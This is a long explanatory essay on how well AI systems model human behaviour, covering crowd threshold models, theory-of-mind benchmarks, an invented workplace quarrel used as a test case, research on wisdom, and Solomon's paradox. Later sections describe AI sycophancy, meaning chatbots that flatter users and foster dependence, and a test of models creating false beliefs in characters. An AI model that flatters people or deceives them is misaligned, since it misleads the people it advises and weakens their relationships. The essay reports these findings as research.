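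Each person in the crowd has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 joins once 50 others have. Granovetter imagines 100 people, one with each threshold from 0 to 99.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That makes one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Now there are two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until the person with threshold 99 sees 99 rioters and becomes the hundredth and last to join.

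If the person whose threshold was 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other 99 people were unchanged, the riot would end with a single rioter. The first person would still break the window, but the two people who would join if they saw two rioters would see only one, so nobody else would join.

A rule for working this out is to begin with zero rioters and repeatedly count the people whose threshold is no higher than the current number of rioters:

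- In the first crowd, the count goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and on to 100.
- In the second crowd, it goes 0, 1, 1 and stays there.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any survey to detect. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would nevertheless describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as decent citizens watching a lunatic. An AI that learned about people from newspapers would wrongly conclude that the two crowds had very different motives.

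This crowd's behaviour is fragile because exactly one person has each threshold. Granovetter also considered more realistic crowds, whose thresholds follow a bell curve. Suppose 100 people have an average threshold of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much their thresholds vary, is 12, the riot stops at about four people. If it is 13, almost everyone joins. The outcome changes at about 12.2. So an AI could know the average exactly, estimate the standard deviation to within 10%, and still not know whether to expect about four rioters or almost 100.

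The same reasoning applies to flood evacuations, because people are more likely to leave when they see their neighbours go. Suppose all 100 households on a street left in each of the last five floods, in a chain like Granovetter's. The second to leave was always a woman who now has a bedridden father to look after. This year, seeing one neighbour leave isn't enough to make her go, so the other 98 households stay too. Nothing in the five earlier evacuations showed that this could happen, so a model of human behaviour trained on them would predict that everyone leaves.

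Simulated people are a poor guide to unexpected events because language models tend to make them too much alike. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiments, two simulated Koreans with the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents. Such a simulation might predict the average household well, but it is likely to leave out the few unusual households that start or stop a chain of events.

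Real crowds are less fragile than the first example in one respect, because people don't count rioters exactly and somebody may join on impulse and restart a stalled chain. Most crowds are also far from the dividing line between dispersing and rioting. An AI that predicts a concert audience will go home afterwards will almost always be right. A genuine record of such successes therefore gives little evidence of how well the AI would predict the rare crowd close to that line.

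### Conditions that AI itself creates

AI also creates social conditions without precedent, in which people can talk to a machine that answers like a friend, or worry that software will take a job they trained for years to do. Predicting how people will behave as these experiences spread partly means predicting how the experiences will change them.

Public opinion already provides a small example. In early 2026, 25% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. Only 3% of the AI digital twins gave that answer, which did not reflect how interested people had become. The twins also gave badly wrong answers about the effects that people expected data centres to have.

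People may also adapt to being predicted. Suppose the shopkeepers learn that the town's AI sends police patrols to streets where it expects residents to refuse to leave. Those who want a patrol now have a reason to say they will refuse, and the AI's data on refusals become less useful each time it acts on them. This is the Lucas critique again, but an AI that revises its plans every hour could make a pattern unreliable much sooner than a government that revises its budget once a year.

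The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, worries that simulations of people could gradually get worse. If researchers publish findings from simulated people, later models will learn from those findings, and the people they simulate will be based partly on earlier simulations. Fresh data from real people would limit the damage, but cheap simulation reduces the incentive to collect it.

### Causal theory in new situations

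New situations may still be predictable in principle. Engineers could work out a spacecraft's path to the Moon before anything had flown there because their theory of gravity applied there too. A good theory of human behaviour might likewise let an AI identify what causes people to act and work out what the same causes would produce in circumstances nobody has seen.

Lucas proposed something like this. He wanted economists to stop relying on patterns such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and instead model what a policy change does not affect, such as what people want and what they can do. An AI that knew the residents wanted to stay with their possessions, and left only because nobody would rescue them, could have predicted the effect of the boats without having seen any.

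Some knowledge about people still applies in disasters. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, argued that panic is rare and that people generally try to help one another, although films lead many people to expect mass panic. A family that stays together on an ordinary day will probably try to stay together in a record flood. An AI that knew this would expect the woman on the low streets to stay with her father.

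*General Social Agents* (2025), by Benjamin Manning and John Horton, tests whether language models can apply theory in this way. Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new strategic games, in which each player's reward depends on what the others choose. Nobody had played these games before, so a model could not have memorised the results. They gave AI agents written instructions based on theories of how people reason about other players. They then selected and adjusted the agents using human choices from a small set of "seed" games, which were conceptually related to the new games but had different structures.

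People then played a random sample of 1,500 of the new games. On average, the agents predicted people's first choices better than the standard game theory solution, which assumes fully rational players, and better than the same language model without the special instructions. In a separate small set of new games, the agents also predicted people's choices better than the most relevant published data from human players did.

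This result is the best evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat patterns it has already seen. The agents' advantage came from combining theory with data, and it appeared in games whose rules differed from those of the seed games. The unmodified model did worse, although its training text presumably included a great deal of game theory, which evidently wasn't enough on its own.

Still, even in a new game, the players know the rules and rewards, nobody is afraid, and no one has to hide a preference from the police. The test also covered only people's initial choices, before they could learn from one another. In a flood, most of the task is working out what people think they are deciding. The shopkeeper is protecting his stock from looters, while the AI may assume he is considering how deep the water is.

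A correct theory can also be insufficient to predict an outcome. Granovetter's theory explains exactly why a crowd riots or doesn't, but nobody can use it to predict that the second crowd will have only one rioter without knowing that one person will join only after two others have. An AI can learn from the theory that the result depends on a few people it knows little about. On the street that had emptied five times, that would be a reason to send someone to look.

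## Testing whether an AI grasps the mental states behind a conflict

Conflicts are a good test of whether an AI understands people, because a quarrel often depends on what each side believes about the other's motives. This makes a quarrel harder to forecast than the number of households that will leave a street, which an AI can predict without knowing what any of them thinks of its neighbours. One of the classic tests of theory of mind uses a much simpler story about a marble.

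### Sally and Anne

A child watches a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A child who says "the box" has reported the marble's actual location instead of where Sally thinks it is.

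Psychologists call this a *false-belief task*. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

Even so, the answers are hard to interpret. Gurney cites evidence that three-year-olds do much better when experimenters reduce the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to be swayed by one's own knowledge. Apparent success can also mislead. In another experiment, people responded faster when a figure on a screen shared their perspective, which looked like automatic mind-reading, but researchers got the same result when they replaced the figure with an arrow.

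By 2024 language models were doing well on false-belief tasks, in studies by Michal Kosinski and others. But Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, cite Tomer Ullman's 2023 finding that small changes to a story could alter the models' performance. For example, the box Anne moves Sally's marble to might be made of glass. Sally can then see the marble as she walks in, so she will go to the box. A model that has read hundreds of versions of the original may still answer "the basket". Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, give this as a reason to distrust the classic task, since a model can recognise the story's pattern without following what Sally knows.

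Recent models do very well on new stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 591 new stories modelled on a booklet that psychologists use to test theory of mind. A model got credit for a story only if it answered every question about it correctly in its own words. For 399 of the stories, the text contained everything needed to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% of these right from the text alone, and 98% of those mainly about beliefs, compared with 76% and 84% for people. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 79% overall.

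The hardest stories combined what one character wants with what another believes about it. In one, Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then shouts that he wants the blue robot instead, but she doesn't hear. The car has sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised to find the robot in the bag, and the model has to explain why. The correct answer is that he thought his mother had heard him, so he took her to mean that the robots were gone. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of such stories right from the text alone but only 29% when it also saw illustrations. People got 25% either way. Since the original versions suit young children, the low human score may reflect inattention or strict marking as much as real difficulty.

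There is also some evidence that models learn more than a trick for one kind of story. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on questions about mental states and questions about what a speaker implies. Models that did better on one tended to do better on the other (correlation 0.68). After allowing for model size, scores on mental states predicted scores on implied meaning better than general language scores did. The researchers also examined the models' internals and found suggestive evidence that the two skills share some of the same machinery.

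### Mara and Jon

Understanding a workplace quarrel takes more than predicting where Sally will look for her marble. Jon has prepared a presentation for a client at ten o'clock. At half past nine, Tom tells their colleague Mara that Jon has gone home ill. She can't reach Jon, so she gives the presentation from his slides. But Jon is well and has gone to collect the printed handouts. He gets back at a quarter past ten and hears the client congratulating Mara. Last year she accepted praise for a report that was mostly his, so he concludes that she wants the credit again. He hardly speaks to her all afternoon. Mara assumes he is feverish and tells him to go home, which he takes as an attempt to get rid of him.

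A tester can ask an AI what each person believed, what motivated them, and what they think motivated the other. The tester then changes one fact. In the new version, Tom tells Mara that Jon is well and has gone to fetch the handouts, and she gives the presentation anyway.

| Question | Mara thought Jon was ill | Mara knew Jon was well |
|---|---|---|
| Was Jon ill? | No | No |
| What did Mara believe about his health? | He was ill | He was well |
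| Why did she give the presentation? | To stand in for him | The story doesn't settle it |
| What does Jon think her motive was? | She wanted the credit | She wanted the credit |
| Is he right? | Nothing suggests so | Perhaps |
| How does Mara explain his silence? | He is feverish | She can't blame a fever, and may guess that he resents her |
| What might a mediator say? | "Jon, Tom told Mara you had gone home ill." | "Mara, why did you start without Jon?" |

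Jon's view of Mara must be the same in both versions, because he knows nothing about what Tom told her. An AI that changes its answer has confused its own knowledge with Jon's, like a child who says that Sally will look in the box.

An AI can make a different kind of error about Mara's motive. Even when she knows that Jon is well, she may act simply because she thinks it rude to keep the client waiting, not because she wants the credit. An AI that states the worse motive as a fact repeats Jon's mistake, though with slightly better evidence.

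The choice of remark depends on all the other answers. Telling Jon about Tom's message would probably end the quarrel in the original story, but in the altered one it would be a lie. Some friendly remarks do harm in both stories. "The client loved it, Jon" is true and kindly meant, but Jon would hear that Mara's performance was a triumph. Asking Mara to apologise for taking the credit sounds fair, but in the original story the mediator would be endorsing Jon's false account of what happened.

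The tester could also leave Mara's belief unchanged and have Tom tell Jon what he had said to her. Jon should then see Mara's motive differently, while Mara's view of his silence should stay the same. If an AI gets all three versions right, a memorised story can't easily explain its success, although three versions of one quarrel are still a very small test.

### Disputes over facts and over values

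Tom's message can end the quarrel because Jon and Mara disagree about what happened. They might instead agree on every fact but quarrel because Jon thinks whoever does the work should present it and Mara thinks the work belongs to the team. More information about Tom would not help them settle that quarrel.

*Decoding cultural conflicts*, a study of how people interpret disagreements, illustrates different sources of disagreement with a company that is considering a daycare centre. Two employees may disagree about whether it would help parents. Or they may agree that it would, but disagree about whether it is fair to employees without children. In an in-between case, both may believe that the centre would help parents and leave out everyone else, and argue only because the discussion has drawn their attention to different parts of that belief.

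Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell such disputes apart, using short invented cases from an earlier experiment with people. Both models understood the distinction about as well as people did. But when speakers disagreed about values, both models overestimated the speakers' disagreement about cause and effect and underestimated their moral disagreement. GPT-4 did this most when the questions used concrete language about the issue. A mediator with this bias would keep explaining Tom's message to two people who are arguing about who owns the work.

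Both models are old, and later research doesn't settle whether newer ones share the bias. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed three debates about the risks of AI and found that differences over values were never the largest source of disagreement. The speakers differed more over what would happen and how the world works. This finding may be accurate for these debates, whose speakers were mostly experts, or the speakers may have tended to leave their values unstated. *Why They Disagree* raises this objection and answers it partly by recovering premises that speakers left implicit. Invented cases have an advantage here, because the researcher decides in advance what the characters disagree about.

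A mediator has to notice that a conflict has begun before choosing what to say. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tests this with 1,661 dialogues between people from different cultures. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour. Models without special training found the turn where the conflict started less than 33% of the time, apparently because they relied on its position in the dialogue rather than on what the people said. After training on this collection, three open models found it more than 91% of the time, but they may have learned only how these particular dialogues introduce a conflict.

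An earlier experiment was more favourable to an untrained model. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* used simulated disputes between buyers and sellers, and found that GPT intervened more often when frustration was high or when the talks would end without agreement. People who compared its interventions with those of novice human mediators thought GPT's were better timed and more likely to lead to a resolution. However, their opinions are weaker evidence than data on whether disputes were actually resolved.

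### Choosing a remark that works

Real arguments online provide one way to check what effect a choice of words had. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, took 200 posts, each with one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't, and asked models to pick the reply that had changed the poster's mind.

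The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, chose correctly 76% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. Three computer science students averaged 60%, and the best of them scored 75%. But each student judged only 20 pairs, so one more correct answer would have raised the best student's score to 80%. The successful replies were also 56% longer on average, which gives a model a clue unrelated to the person being persuaded. When the researchers removed the pairs with the most unequal lengths, every model's accuracy fell modestly, and Qwen still scored highest.

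Zamani and colleagues also had the models predict what the original poster would believe, feel and intend after reading each reply. The models chose from four options without seeing the poster's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about beliefs 83% of the time, intentions 80.5% and emotions 59%. The best student scored 85%, 85% and 65%. Models that were better at this task were not always better at picking the persuasive reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted beliefs more accurately than its predecessor V3.2 (80% versus about 74%) but was worse at picking the persuasive reply (62% versus 69%).

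Mara and Jon share their office with other people, and a remark that calms Jon may annoy Tom. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) presents a test called SocialMindChange that includes this complication. The test follows 1,200 invented groups of four people through five connected scenes each. The model plays one character, who tries to improve another's state of mind without provoking the rest of the group. All the questions are multiple choice, even though the aim is to guide a conversation.

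Five graduate students answered 76.6% of a sample correctly. Nine models averaged 22.4%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%. GPT-4o scored between 62% and 77% on choosing the next remark, depending on which mental state the question concerned. It scored only 33% to 41% on predicting what the remark would do, explaining why it would work or planning all five scenes, while the students scored 75% to 79% on these tasks. A model can learn that supportive remarks are usually correct without working out how a particular one, such as "The client loved it, Jon", will affect four particular people, and so might choose it when it is wrong.

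None of the nine models is newer than 2024, so the gap is weak evidence of how current models compare with people. DeepSeek-V2's score of 4.2% is also suspicious. It is so low for a multiple-choice test that trouble with the answer format is a more likely cause than poor social understanding.

### Acting on what others know

An AI agent that arranges meetings and forwards messages affects what people believe even when it doesn't argue with them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of influence by reversing the Sally and Anne story. The player has to make a character believe something by moving people and objects between rooms, rather than say what she believes. In a practice task, Olivia must end up believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. One solution is to put the laptop in the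 drawer while she watches, send her out and then move it to the cabinet.

Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with one person attempting each. On the tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34%. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants, though its success varied more than theirs when the setting of the same tasks changed, such as from a hotel to a wedding reception. The comparison is rough because the participants dragged pictures around a screen, after people had done surprisingly badly with text in a pilot, and anyone who failed the two practice tasks was excluded.

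The models also answered ordinary questions about stories in which the same beliefs came about. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks but could bring those beliefs about in only 34%. GPT-5 had similar scores for answering (77%) and acting (80%), but it often succeeded on different items. It produced the required beliefs in 74 cases where it had failed the matching questions, and failed to produce them in 62 where it had answered correctly. A model's score on questions can therefore overstate or understate how well it will do when it has to act.

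All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues regard this as mildly good news, since deception is usually the more worrying use of the skill. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models. The characters also went wherever the player sent them, whereas Jon might not.

Coordination games are another way to test whether a model keeps track of who knows what. In one designed by Rocca and colleagues, two AI players see the same four words and try to pick the same one without communicating. They have to find a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each player has a profession. Suppose a baker and a chemist see "bread", "acid", "mixture" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "mixture", which suits both professions. If the baker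 knows the chemist's profession but the chemist doesn't know the baker's, both should choose "acid", because the chemist's profession is the only one they both know. If neither knows the other's profession, they should ignore professions and choose "time".

Of 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the others succeeded in about 20 to 30% of games when only one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, nearly all the models failed unless the instructions told them to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that hint. The models usually chose a word connected with their own profession, as though the other player knew it. Mara could make the same error by assuming Jon knows what Tom told her. Rocca and colleagues report no human scores for comparison, so it isn't clear how many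 pairs of people would settle on "time".

Working out what someone believes is also harder than using a belief that has been supplied. Xie and colleagues separated the two with a 50-round game of hide-and-seek, in which the hider picks one of two options and the seeker tries to pick the same one. The opponents were computer programs that learned from the other player's moves by known rules, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each program predicted at any point in the game.

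In one test, GPT-5.4 chose a move after seeing a record of earlier rounds. It picked the best move 66.7% of the time, and 96.3% when the researchers also told it what the opponent believed. In a separate test, it estimated that belief from the record alone, less accurately than a constant guess of 50%. Asking it to report the belief before predicting the next move made no reliable difference to the prediction. The first result rests on only 54 decisions per condition, the opponents were not human, and there were no human players for comparison. But the difference between being told a belief and inferring it matters in almost any test of social understanding, including the one with Mara and Jon. If the story says that Mara thought Jon was ill, the tester has done the hardest part for the AI. A better version would mention Tom's message and a "get well soon" text that Jon never saw, and let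 the AI infer the beliefs from them.

### When it is worth reasoning about minds

Most disagreements at work don't need this much psychology. If two people book the same meeting room, the quickest solution is to find another room. An AI that starts by asking what each person secretly wants will waste time and may invent a grievance. Gurney offers a model of when an AI in a conflict should reason about the other side's mind and when it should do something simpler. He cites research in which reasoning about what others think you are thinking helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simple ones.

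The model is a diagram of causes. It starts from how complex the conflict is, how much relevant information one side has and the other lacks, whether the conflict has a solution that someone could calculate, and how sophisticated the agent is. These affect the signals that the agent observes, its estimate of the other side's sophistication, and its chance of finding the calculated solution. The agent begins to reason about the other mind if

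(a × hidden information) + (b × (1 − solvability)) + (c × |R − 1|) > threshold

Hidden information and solvability each range from 0 to 1. Solvability is how well the agent can work out a solution without considering anyone's mind. R is the agent's sophistication divided by its estimate of the other side's, and |R − 1| is how far that ratio is from 1. The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts.

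Gurney gives no values, but suppose that all three weights and the threshold are 1, and that the two sides seem equally sophisticated, which adds 0 to the total. The room booking might have 0.1 for hidden information and 0.9 for solvability. The total is then 0.1 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the agent should just look for a free room. Jon's quarrel with Mara might have 0.8 and 0.3. That gives 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.5, which is above the threshold, so he should think about what she knew.

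A second rule determines whether the agent trusts its conclusion about the other person. Strong signals and high sophistication raise a score, and complexity lowers it. If the score is too low, the agent discards the conclusion and relies on calculation or intuition. In a very complicated conflict, an agent might therefore work to understand the other side and then ignore its own conclusion, which is sensible only if the conclusion was poor.

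One problem is that the formula uses the true amount of hidden information, which Jon can't know because he has no idea that Tom said anything. The formula also adds its parts together, so an agent could pass the threshold when nothing is hidden, although Gurney describes hidden information as a necessary condition. He notes that multiplying the parts would fix this but prefers to settle the question by experiment.

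Estimating the other side's sophistication causes a subtler problem. In the model, agents start by assuming that others resemble themselves and adjust as they observe more. Suppose an agent has a sophistication of 0.9 and its observations suggest 0.3 for the other person. If it gives its own level 90% of the weight, its estimate is 0.84 and R is about 1.07. If it gives its own level only 10%, its estimate is 0.36 and R is 2.5. So an agent that strongly assumes everyone thinks as it does will see little reason to examine others' thinking, even though it most needs to.

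No one has yet validated the model. Gurney leaves the weights and several functions to be worked out through future simulations and experiments with people, and covers only one encounter between two parties. Still, the model suggests two improvements to existing tests. The tests should include quarrels that can be explained without psychology, to catch an AI that sees hidden motives where there are none. They should also score an AI's understanding of the other person separately from its conduct, because an agent can understand someone correctly and still act badly, or misunderstand them and act well by luck.

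### How a good score can mislead

A model's training data may include the test it is given, so it helps to keep the answers secret. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, a 2024 study by Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, gave five chatbots a test whose answer key had never been public. The test had twelve awkward social situations, with four possible responses to each. On a scale from −24 to +24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 and 276 human applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. The other four chatbots did at least about as well as the applicants.

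Keeping the answer key secret doesn't make its answers right, though. The key came from the ratings of 109 experts, so a high score means agreement with them. In one situation, no chatbot ever chose the response that the experts considered best, though 59% of the applicants did. Either the chatbots all missed something or there was a reasonable objection to that response that the key didn't allow for. Gemini and the you.com assistant were also inconsistent, each rating the same response as the best in one run and the worst in another.

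Emotions are especially hard to grade. In the Reddit test, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the poster's reply and wrote down what the poster felt, along with three wrong alternatives. The three students read the same reply and chose among these options, and any two of them agreed only 70 to 75% of the time. When people who have read the reply disagree this often about the emotion in it, a model's score of 59% without seeing the reply is hard to interpret.

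Language models often write the tests they are given. Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the words for their game, and the same model was by far the best player. It may be better at tracking what others know, but a model could also have an advantage with word associations it produced itself. Models don't always do best on tests they wrote, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions for the Reddit test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still beat it on beliefs, emotions and intentions.

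The correct answers on such a test also depend on culture. The experts in the study by Mittelstädt and colleagues were Western, and the researchers warn that a high score may show only that a chatbot shares Western standards. In some offices, people would think Mara had failed Jon if she had let the client wait, while in others they would object to her opening his slides without permission. An AI can't judge how insulted Jon is entitled to feel without knowing which kind of office this is, but a test with a single answer key rewards it for assuming one kind.

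People usually describe a quarrel to an AI from their own side, and a chatbot trained on people's approval also has an incentive to agree with them. If Jon writes that Mara stole his presentation, he may rate a wrong answer that takes his side as more perceptive than a correct one that doesn't. A tester can check for this by having Jon, Mara and Tom each tell the story with the same facts. The AI may vary its tone, but it should give all three the same account of what happened.

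### A convincing test

A convincing test would use new quarrels between real people. Before any mediator spoke to them, researchers would ask each person privately what they had believed, what they had wanted and what they thought the other person wanted. These statements would be a better standard for judging an AI's answers than an outsider's opinion, though still imperfect. Someone may not admit that he was jealous of a colleague's ease with a client, or may not have noticed it. The researchers should record such doubts and give an AI credit for saying that it isn't sure.

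The AI would receive the messages and conversations that a human mediator would see, without a summary of anyone's beliefs, and could ask questions. Experienced mediators and ordinary competent adults would work from the same material. Comparing the AI only with novices is too low a standard for deciding whether to rely on it, and three or five students are too few to measure how well people do at the task.

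The researchers would also need quarrels written for the test, in versions that differ by a single fact, because real quarrels don't come in such versions. Some changes should affect only one person's belief, some should turn a misunderstanding into a conflict of values, and some should make no difference. People from several countries would write and judge the cases, and the researchers would replace cases once they became public.

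Finally, researchers would test the AI as a mediator by assigning disputes at random to the AI, to a human mediator or to nobody. They would need the group without a mediator because many disputes fade by themselves. To measure the outcome, they could use a technique from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026). Before a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller, each participant divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they matter. Researchers can then check whether the settlement gave each side what it cared about most, as well as whether both sides said they were satisfied.

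Mara and Jon would need a longer follow-up. They might shake hands in front of the mediator because it is the easiest way to end the meeting. It would be more informative to check a month later whether Jon still tells Mara when he is going out to fetch the handouts.

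## What wise action requires beyond understanding people

An AI could answer every question about Mara and Jon correctly and still make their quarrel worse, for example by explaining Jon's resentment to both of them in front of the client. What people call wisdom also includes the ability to judge when to speak, whom to ask first and whose interests should come first, and an AI could lack that ability even if it knew why people act.

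### Wisdom, intelligence, empathy and goodness

A swindler who preys on lonely widowers may understand their motives better than their own children do, but he isn't wise in the sense psychologists use. Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) defines wisdom as sound judgment in complex situations. Wise people recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider several perspectives and balance competing interests for a common good. The swindler may do the first two well, but he doesn't balance interests for a common good.

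Intelligence is often enough to solve problems with a right answer, such as when the river will peak, but not to decide whether to risk a driver's life to fetch a man who may not want to leave. Empathy, or feeling with another person, can distort such decisions. Someone moved by the woman's distress might send her the only van with a ramp and forget the nursing home. According to Grossmann, psychologists still disagree about whether empathy is part of wisdom.

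Good people can be foolish. A neighbour who drives into a flood to save someone, and then needs rescuing himself, has an admirable motive but acts unwisely. It is harder to say whether a wise person can be bad, because most psychological models count concern for others as part of wisdom. If those models are right, a wise AI would care about people by definition, but the definition doesn't make such an AI any easier to build.

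*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason why concern for others and good judgment might go together. People who deal with the same partners repeatedly, or who have a reputation to protect, often do best for themselves by serving the common good. This reason would not apply to an AI that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

### Problems that calculation can't solve

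Johnson and colleagues, who include Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argue that people need wisdom for *intractable* problems, which analysis alone can't solve. They list seven kinds of intractable problem, all of which can arise in a flood.

| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values have no common scale | A man's wish to stay at home against a driver's safety |
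| Transformative | The outcome changes what people want | Families who move uphill may come to prefer it there |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | The phones fail and rumours replace the official warnings |
| Chaotic | Small differences at the start have large effects | One neighbour's departure empties a street |
| Non-stationary | The process itself keeps changing | People gradually stop trusting the siren |
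| Out-of-distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | The river rises two metres above its record |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer takes too much computing to find | Planning every bus, road and household together |

People approach such problems with *object-level strategies*, which suggest what to do. These include rules of thumb (such as moving the frail first), stories about how the night might go, and formal tools (such as the river forecast). People have many of these strategies, and they often conflict even when each is good advice, as with "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost".

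A wise person therefore also needs *metacognitive strategies* for managing their other strategies. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) defines *metacognition* as the ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own thinking. In this account, a person uses metacognition to gather the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and check whether the result makes sense.

Johnson and colleagues name six processes that do this work. The town's AI could use all of them on the night when its records list the low streets as empty:

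- *Intellectual humility* is awareness of what one does and doesn't know. The AI notices that its list relies on phone signals, so a house without a working phone looks empty.
- *Perspective seeking* means drawing on other points of view. The AI asks the bus driver what he saw on his last trip.
- *Epistemic deference* is willingness to accept someone else's expertise. The driver saw a light in the end house, and the AI believes him over its own list.
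- *Context adaptability* means noticing how a case resembles or differs from others. The list was accurate in earlier floods, but in those the power stayed on and people could charge their phones.
- *Scenario flexibility* means considering several ways that events could unfold, including one in which somebody is asleep upstairs.
- *Viewpoint balancing* means recognising and reconciling different interests, such as those of the low streets and of the hospital that the relief gate would protect.

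The AI could do all this without knowing why the woman stayed. Similarly, one of the paper's examples of wisdom is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history. An AI with a mediocre understanding of people might therefore act more wisely than an insightful AI that never doubted itself.

But these habits can't fully make up for a poor understanding of people. The AI has to suspect a mistake before it asks the driver, and an AI that wrongly thinks the shy woman prefers staying at home will see her stay home, just as it predicted. It also can't ask about everything in thousands of households, so it needs some idea of where surprises are likely, which depends partly on understanding people.

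### Measuring wise reasoning in people

Asking people whether they are wise doesn't work well, because they may give the answer that makes them look good. Psychologists often present people with a conflict instead and ask how they are thinking about it.

Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, asked 104 students in romantic relationships to imagine an infidelity. Half imagined that their own partner had slept with a close friend, and the others imagined this happening to their best friend. The students then rated how important it was to know more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also described how the future might unfold. Judges counted the different outcomes in each description without knowing which version the student had read.

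Students who thought about their friend averaged 0.49 on the combined score, while those who thought about themselves averaged −0.51. The gap is large because the standard deviation within each group was only about 0.7 to 1. Grossmann and Kross named the pattern after King Solomon, who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly.

They argue that people see more when they are less absorbed in their own side. In a second experiment, with 120 students, they told some to think about the infidelity using "I" and "me", and others to use their own name and "he" or "she". Using the third person eliminated the gap. In a third experiment, 469 adults considered a betrayal involving a friend or relative, and the same technique narrowed the gap. People aged 60 to 80 did no better than people aged 20 to 40. In a later study of 399 people, *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's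 Paradox*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) linked the gap to a more positive mood and less self-centred thinking when people consider someone else's conflict.

The effect is probably smaller than the first experiment suggests. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 comparisons from six studies and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations. Smaller samples produced larger gaps, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Lin and colleagues did not test for this.

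The gap also depends on the measure. It averaged 0.61 with questions like those above but only 0.23 with the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which asks people to rate 21 ways of thinking about a conflict. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) had 469 people use this scale to rate how useful each way of thinking would be, from 1 to 5. Americans averaged 3.58 for their own conflicts and 3.74 for a friend's, while Chinese participants averaged 3.92 and 3.97. The difference between the two countries' gaps was not statistically significant.

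Someone can rate putting oneself in the other person's shoes as very useful and never do it. People also score higher for seeking compromise, whether or not compromise is sensible. A student who decides to leave an unfaithful partner at once may be making an excellent decision. Grossmann himself complains that questionnaires without context can't show whether a strategy suits the situation. These experiments are good evidence that distance changes how people think about a conflict, but they don't establish that it leads to better decisions.

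### Whether an AI's outside position helps

An AI has no partner to lose and no presentation to take credit for. If distance helps people reason about a quarrel, an AI should be able to think about Jon's quarrel more clearly than Jon can. It loses that advantage if it flatters him.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who received flattering AI advice about a conflict were less willing to repair the relationship than people who received less flattering advice, by 28% in an experiment with hypothetical chats and 10% in one with live chats. The flattering AI was also less likely to prompt them to consider the other person's view. They still trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

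Many people would choose this kind of adviser. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked flattering AI over more balanced versions. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Jon might therefore leave such a conversation more certain that Mara stole his presentation. The flattery is at fault, not the adviser's outside position, since the less flattering versions did better.

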